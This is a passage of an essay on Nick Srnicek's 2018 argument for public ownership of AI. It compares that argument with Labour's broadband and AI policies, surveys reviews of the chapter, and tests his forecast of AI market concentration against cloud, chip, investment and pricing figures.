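The manifesto therefore shared Srnicek's preference for public ownership without adopting his main proposal. The broadband plan's resemblance to his ideas is not evidence that it came from him. McDonnell's example in the broadband speech was South Korea, whose government had begun a national internet project in the 1990s. In *We need a full public service internet* (The Conversation, 2019), Christian Fuchs welcomed the plan but also wanted action on digital monopolies and surveillance. Labour lost the election, so British Broadband was never created.

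### The Action Plan of 2025

Labour returned to power in July 2024 under Keir Starmer, and the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. According to Shearer and Davies, the government wanted to provide the compute, data and skilled people that AI needs, to spread the technology through public services and private companies, and to build up British AI companies that could reduce the country's reliance on foreign ones. McDonnell had spoken in 2019 of taking on the multinationals, but Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, said the government should show "a sense of humility" towards companies such as Google and Microsoft.

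Compute, data and skilled labour are also the three inputs in Srnicek's 2020 essay. He examined them to explain why a few companies would control AI, whereas the government mainly hoped that supplying them would attract investment. Shearer and Davies objected that this policy would change where companies build AI but not who owns it. A British champion could behave like an American one, or an American company could buy it, as Google bought DeepMind. They also feared that the state would subsidise private companies and get no rights or stakes in return.

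They want the government to attach conditions to companies' use of public infrastructure, such as ownership stakes, shared access to privately held data, or the open release of models, but they do not call for nationalisation. They also suggest that a planned National Data Library should favour smaller organisations, public bodies and non-profits, which would partly address Srnicek's worry that the largest companies gain most from open data. Their conditions resemble the bargain he had proposed for health data, but a government that also supplies the compute has more to bargain with than one that owns only the records.

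## How the chapter was received and how its forecast has fared

Reviewers of *Economics for the Many* mostly ignored Srnicek's chapter. The book came out when Labour looked close to power, so they read it as a draft programme for government and wrote mainly about austerity, tax and nationalisation.

The warmest praise came from Robert Griffiths, general secretary of the Communist Party, who reviewed the book in the Morning Star. He found the ideas of Srnicek and Bria on AI and data "especially fresh and interesting", but wrote only one sentence about them. He complained that the book did not discuss how a left-wing government would deal with economic sabotage. This question is especially awkward for Srnicek, because a company with its servers and engineers abroad could respond to nationalisation by withdrawing its service from Britain.

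Other reviewers on the left did not discuss the chapter. *'Economics for the Many' offer a radical, democratic vision* (2018), an abridged review in Green Left, covers Bria's essay on data but not Srnicek's. Haynes thought the book worth reading but "profoundly unsatisfactory", because its authors rarely showed in detail what a workable policy would look like. He welcomed more co-operatives and mutuals but pointed out that they would leave most of the economy unchanged, and he asked what would happen to companies with global owners. Srnicek admitted to Haberkorn that he had no firm answer to that either.

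Robert Clough complained in the Revolutionary Communist Group's *Economic pipedreams for the politically timid* that the book's contributors asked for too little compared with the Labour left of the 1970s, which had wanted to nationalise the banks and up to 250 of the largest monopolies. Clough did not mention Srnicek, whose plan to socialise the platforms was closer to those demands than anything Clough quoted from the book. He also charged that the contributors expected major reforms without a fight from the people who would lose by them, and it is harder to defend Srnicek against this criticism.

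Critics of Labour's programme used the collection as evidence of what McDonnell would do in office. In *McDonnellomics*, a report for the think tank Policy Exchange, Gudgin, Lightfoot and Zeber (2019) objected that Labour had given little reason for nationalisation beyond redirecting profits and making companies accountable. They added that interest on the debt used to buy the companies would reduce those profits. Srnicek's natural-monopoly argument gives another reason for nationalisation, but it doesn't address the interest payments. In a foreword to the report, the former Labour minister Peter Mandelson worried that McDonnell would revive state control instead of using AI to transform public services. Srnicek, by contrast, saw AI as an industry that the public might need to own.

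### Verdegem's commons

Few scholars seem to have cited the chapter, and the AI Now Institute cited it only in passing in its essay. Verdegem drew on it more in arguing for common ownership of data, compute and skills.

He cites Srnicek alongside Kai-Fu Lee and Varian for the data feedback loop. This makes the loop look less controversial than it was, because Varian objected to it.

Verdegem also lists the stock market values of the largest technology companies as evidence that power was becoming concentrated. Amazon's value rose from $63 billion in April 2010 to $1,749 billion in April 2021. These figures show that investors expected large profits, but not that the profits would come from AI. Baidu, a Chinese search company also on the list, had plenty of data and invested in AI, yet its value fell from $77 billion in 2015 to $73 billion in 2021.

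His remedy addresses each of the three inputs. For data, he discusses trusts, in which a third party controls people's data and allows others to use it for purposes fixed in advance. For compute, he wants governments to pool money for machines that universities, companies and other organisations could share. For skills, he suggests funding universities well enough to keep their researchers, and public IT services well enough to outsource less. Like Srnicek, he thinks breaking up social media platforms could be counterproductive, and he takes platform co-operatives as a model of shared ownership.

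This package deals with a weakness Srnicek identified in 2020, that opening up data on its own mostly helps whoever has the most compute. It would also be expensive. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the cost of the infrastructure the largest AI developers are planning at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Few governments could match that alone, although a public system would not need to be that large to be useful to researchers.

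Other scholars have also studied the hardware that AI runs on. Luitse's *Platform power in AI*, for example, examines how the cloud infrastructures of Amazon, Microsoft and Google developed.

### The forecast of 2018

Srnicek made his most specific forecast in the *Renewal* interview. "On current trends", he told Butler, a few companies would own AI and rent it to everyone else. He expected one or two suppliers to dominate, "Amazon and Google most likely", at least in the West. He said the companies wanted data so that they could be dominant "five or ten years down the line", or roughly between 2023 and 2028.

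The forecast combines four claims, any of which could be right without the others: companies will sell AI as a service, very few companies will supply it, the existing platforms will win, and they will be able to charge high prices.

The claim about services has held up best. Most customers use the leading models over the internet, on machines that the supplier owns or rents, and pay by subscription or by usage. Demand for rented computing has also grown quickly. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026), and ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026) reports that this was 55 per cent more than a year earlier. The total includes ordinary storage and computing, so it overstates what customers spend on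 AI.

However, not everyone pays a fee. In his 2026 interview with The Blockchain Socialist, Srnicek said he expected OpenAI to support its free service with advertising, as Spotify does. People can also download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer. But he pointed out that the most advanced of these models need a cluster of computers, which most users would have to rent. Those users would still pay a fee, but to the owner of the data centre.

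### How many suppliers there are

Whether AI has only a few suppliers depends on the part of the industry. In *Silicon empires*, Srnicek (2026) divides the industry into four layers: hardware, infrastructure, models and applications. Chipmakers supply the hardware. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent them out, developers use them to train models, and other companies build the models into products. The table combines figures from the book, as reported by Čerkez (2026) in *AI interregnum*, with more recent figures for the cloud.

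| Layer | What companies sell | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips for AI calculations | Nvidia has up to 92% of the market for graphics processors |
| Infrastructure | Computing power in data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 67% |
| Models | Trained AI systems | As many as 96 organisations released models in 2023 |
| Applications | Chatbots and other finished products | Many sellers, whose positions change quickly |

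AI hardware is the only market that comes close to having the one or two suppliers Srnicek forecast. Nvidia leads that market, but he did not name the company, and its lead is shrinking as the rival chipmaker AMD and the cloud companies release their own chips.

The cloud figure comes from *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026), which used data from Synergy Research Group. The three companies took about $96 billion of that quarter's $143 billion. They are also taking business from one another, whereas a cartel would probably have more stable shares. In the third quarter, Google's share was three percentage points higher than a year earlier and Amazon's was three points lower (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Google's cloud sales had grown by 103 per cent, although Amazon's were still the largest, at $46 billion.

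The count of 96 organisations overstates the competition among models, because most of those models are no substitute for the best. In late 2026 the leading models come from three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But a customer who wants to sort emails does not need a leading model and has many more suppliers to choose from. Srnicek was right that there would be few suppliers of leading models, but the market is more open than he expected.

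### Two leaders without a platform

Srnicek was right about Google. The company put AI into search and developed leading models, although many people had expected chatbots to draw users away from its search engine. He told The Blockchain Socialist that Google now works at every layer of AI. It has designed its own chips for a decade, and by some estimates it has more compute than anyone else. Because it controls the chips and the models, it can design them to work together and run its models quickly and cheaply.

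Amazon has the largest cloud business but does not make one of the leading models. The other two leading developers are OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither started with a search engine, a shop or a social network, and Anthropic did not exist in 2018.

Their success is strong evidence against Srnicek's claim that only companies with large stores of platform data could do AI. Developers could train their models on text copied from the internet, and he now says everybody has this data. Meta's absence from the three leaders is just as strong evidence, because the owner of Facebook has years of data on an enormous number of people and the money to use it. Records of what people like and whom they know are valuable for choosing advertisements, but much less useful for teaching a program to write code.

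Srnicek still considers data central, but he now emphasises specialised data. He told The Blockchain Socialist that many recent improvements in AI came from a later stage of training, in which developers use material on subjects such as coding and mathematics. He expects biology, health and finance to follow, and thinks companies with data that others cannot get will have the advantage. That is plausible, but such data often belongs to hospitals, banks and software companies, so an AI developer may be able to buy it without first running a platform.

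Srnicek has also stopped describing the AI companies as platforms. He jokes that *Silicon Empires* is a sequel to *Platform Capitalism* in which "there's no platforms and far less capitalism". When a company releases a better model, he says, customers switch to it, because their friends and colleagues do not have to switch too. This is a large change from 2018, when he expected network effects and data together to protect the leaders.

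### Who pays for the newcomers

Even so, Srnicek denies that the newcomers have displaced the incumbents. The publisher's description of *Silicon Empires*, reproduced by Progressive Geographies, presents AI as likely to consolidate the power of the largest technology companies. In the book, Srnicek explains this through their different strategies. Amazon follows an infrastructure strategy, renting computing power to as many users as possible. OpenAI follows a frontier strategy, building the most advanced general models and attracting a mass of users. Google adapts AI tools to many industries, while Meta pursues what he calls an open strategy.

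On this account, Amazon can profit from AI without making the best model, as long as the companies that do make it need Amazon's computers. This keeps part of the 2018 forecast but changes what Amazon rents out. Srnicek had said that Amazon would rent out AI, and renting computers to AI companies is a different business with different competitors.

The evidence of dependence is substantial. Čerkez reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI in 2023. He also describes what Srnicek calls "control without ownership", in which a large company hires a start-up's staff without buying the start-up and so avoids merger review.

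The sums have grown since then. *The AI Demand Bubble*, by the sceptical commentator Ed Zitron on Where's Your Ed At, lists investments made over seven months. Google put $10 billion into Anthropic, with up to $30 billion to follow. Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic and committed a total of $50 billion to OpenAI. Some of this money can return to the investors as sales. If a cloud company invests $5 billion in a developer that then spends $4 billion on the company's servers, the company records $4 billion in revenue and keeps its stake.

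Zitron thinks that the cloud companies have made themselves dependent on two unprofitable customers. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the cloud companies hold the power, because developers cannot build large models without access to compute. But the cloud companies also depend on the developers, and would be in trouble if one of their biggest customers went bankrupt.

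The balance depends on the alternatives each side has. Anthropic trains its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Srnicek sees this as a handicap, because the company cannot adapt its models to a single type of chip as Google does. But it also means no single supplier can shut Anthropic down. Epoch AI concluded from the company's expansion that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Srnicek told The Blockchain Socialist that much of the money for AI comes from private capital markets and sovereign wealth funds, as well as from the largest technology companies. Anthropic can therefore look for investors who do not also rent it computers, although it will still need access to data centres. Synergy now lists Anthropic among the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies, so it has also begun to appear as a supplier in this market.

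The incumbents have kept a great deal of power, as Srnicek says, but they compete with one another. A developer that depends on three competing suppliers is in a much better position than one that depends on a monopoly.

The reviews of *Silicon Empires* contain little criticism. Čerkez called the book "serious and systematic", and the reviewer in Public Seminar (2026) admired its balance between ideological and material explanations. Wray came closest to complaining, noting in *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* that Srnicek does not directly say whether AI will displace hundreds of millions of workers or whether the investment bubble will burst. Wray still welcomed the longer view, and thought a crash was very unlikely to bring down the largest companies.

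Reviewers could have pressed Srnicek on how secure the incumbents' power is. The publisher's description of the book emphasises consolidation, but the Public Seminar reviewer concluded from the book that the alliance between technology companies and the state is fragile and may not last. Events in China are a good reason to be cautious about assuming that the incumbents are secure. From late 2020 the Chinese government fined large technology companies, blocked mergers and stopped Ant Group's $34 billion stock market listing. It was willing to hurt investors, and the companies' size and data gave them little protection.

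### Whether the suppliers can charge high prices

The weakest part of the forecast so far is the claim about prices. Čerkez describes developers repeatedly undercutting one another, which has kept profits low across the industry. Customers can switch easily, so a developer that raises its prices risks losing them.

Open-weight models also limit what the leaders can charge. Suppose a company can process a batch of documents with an open model for $2 and would pay $1 more for a leading model's greater accuracy. The leading supplier can then charge at most $3, however few direct rivals it has. Srnicek recognises this limit but worries it is weakening. He estimated that open models were about six months behind the best closed ones, and expected the gap to grow as training became more expensive. Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba had both kept their latest models closed. In late 2026 the best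 open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind.

There are signs of movement the other way. Srnicek noted that Anthropic had raised prices and limited customers' use of its models, which he took as a sign that investors' subsidies were ending. But Anthropic was also short of compute, and Sean (2026) reported in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* that all three large cloud companies were short of capacity too. Sellers raise prices in a shortage even when they compete. It will be easier to tell whether these companies have monopoly power once new data centres open, because prices should then fall if the companies are competing.

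Low prices could also be a way of building a monopoly. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* estimates that AI chips are useful for one to three years, while companies spread their cost over five or six. If a cloud company spends $60 billion on chips that last three years, it should record a cost of $20 billion a year, but by spreading the cost over six years it records only $10 billion a year. On paper, it can then afford to sell AI cheaply while customers are choosing suppliers, and raise prices once they are established customers.

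However, the accounting affects only when the cost is reported, and the company has still spent the $60 billion. Its investors would have to tolerate the losses when the chips wore out early. The plan also fails if customers leave as soon as prices rise, which they can easily do now.

Srnicek thinks AI companies are trying to make it harder for users to leave. An assistant that knows a person's health, work and travel plans gives better advice than a new one, so the person loses something by switching. He therefore wants people to be able to take their data with them, and models from different companies to work with the same tools. He praises Anthropic for giving the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to other software, to the non-profit Linux Foundation. He also proposes a common collection of open models and software that any country or company could use. In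 2018 he wanted the public to own the monopolies, but these proposals are meant to stop monopolies from forming.
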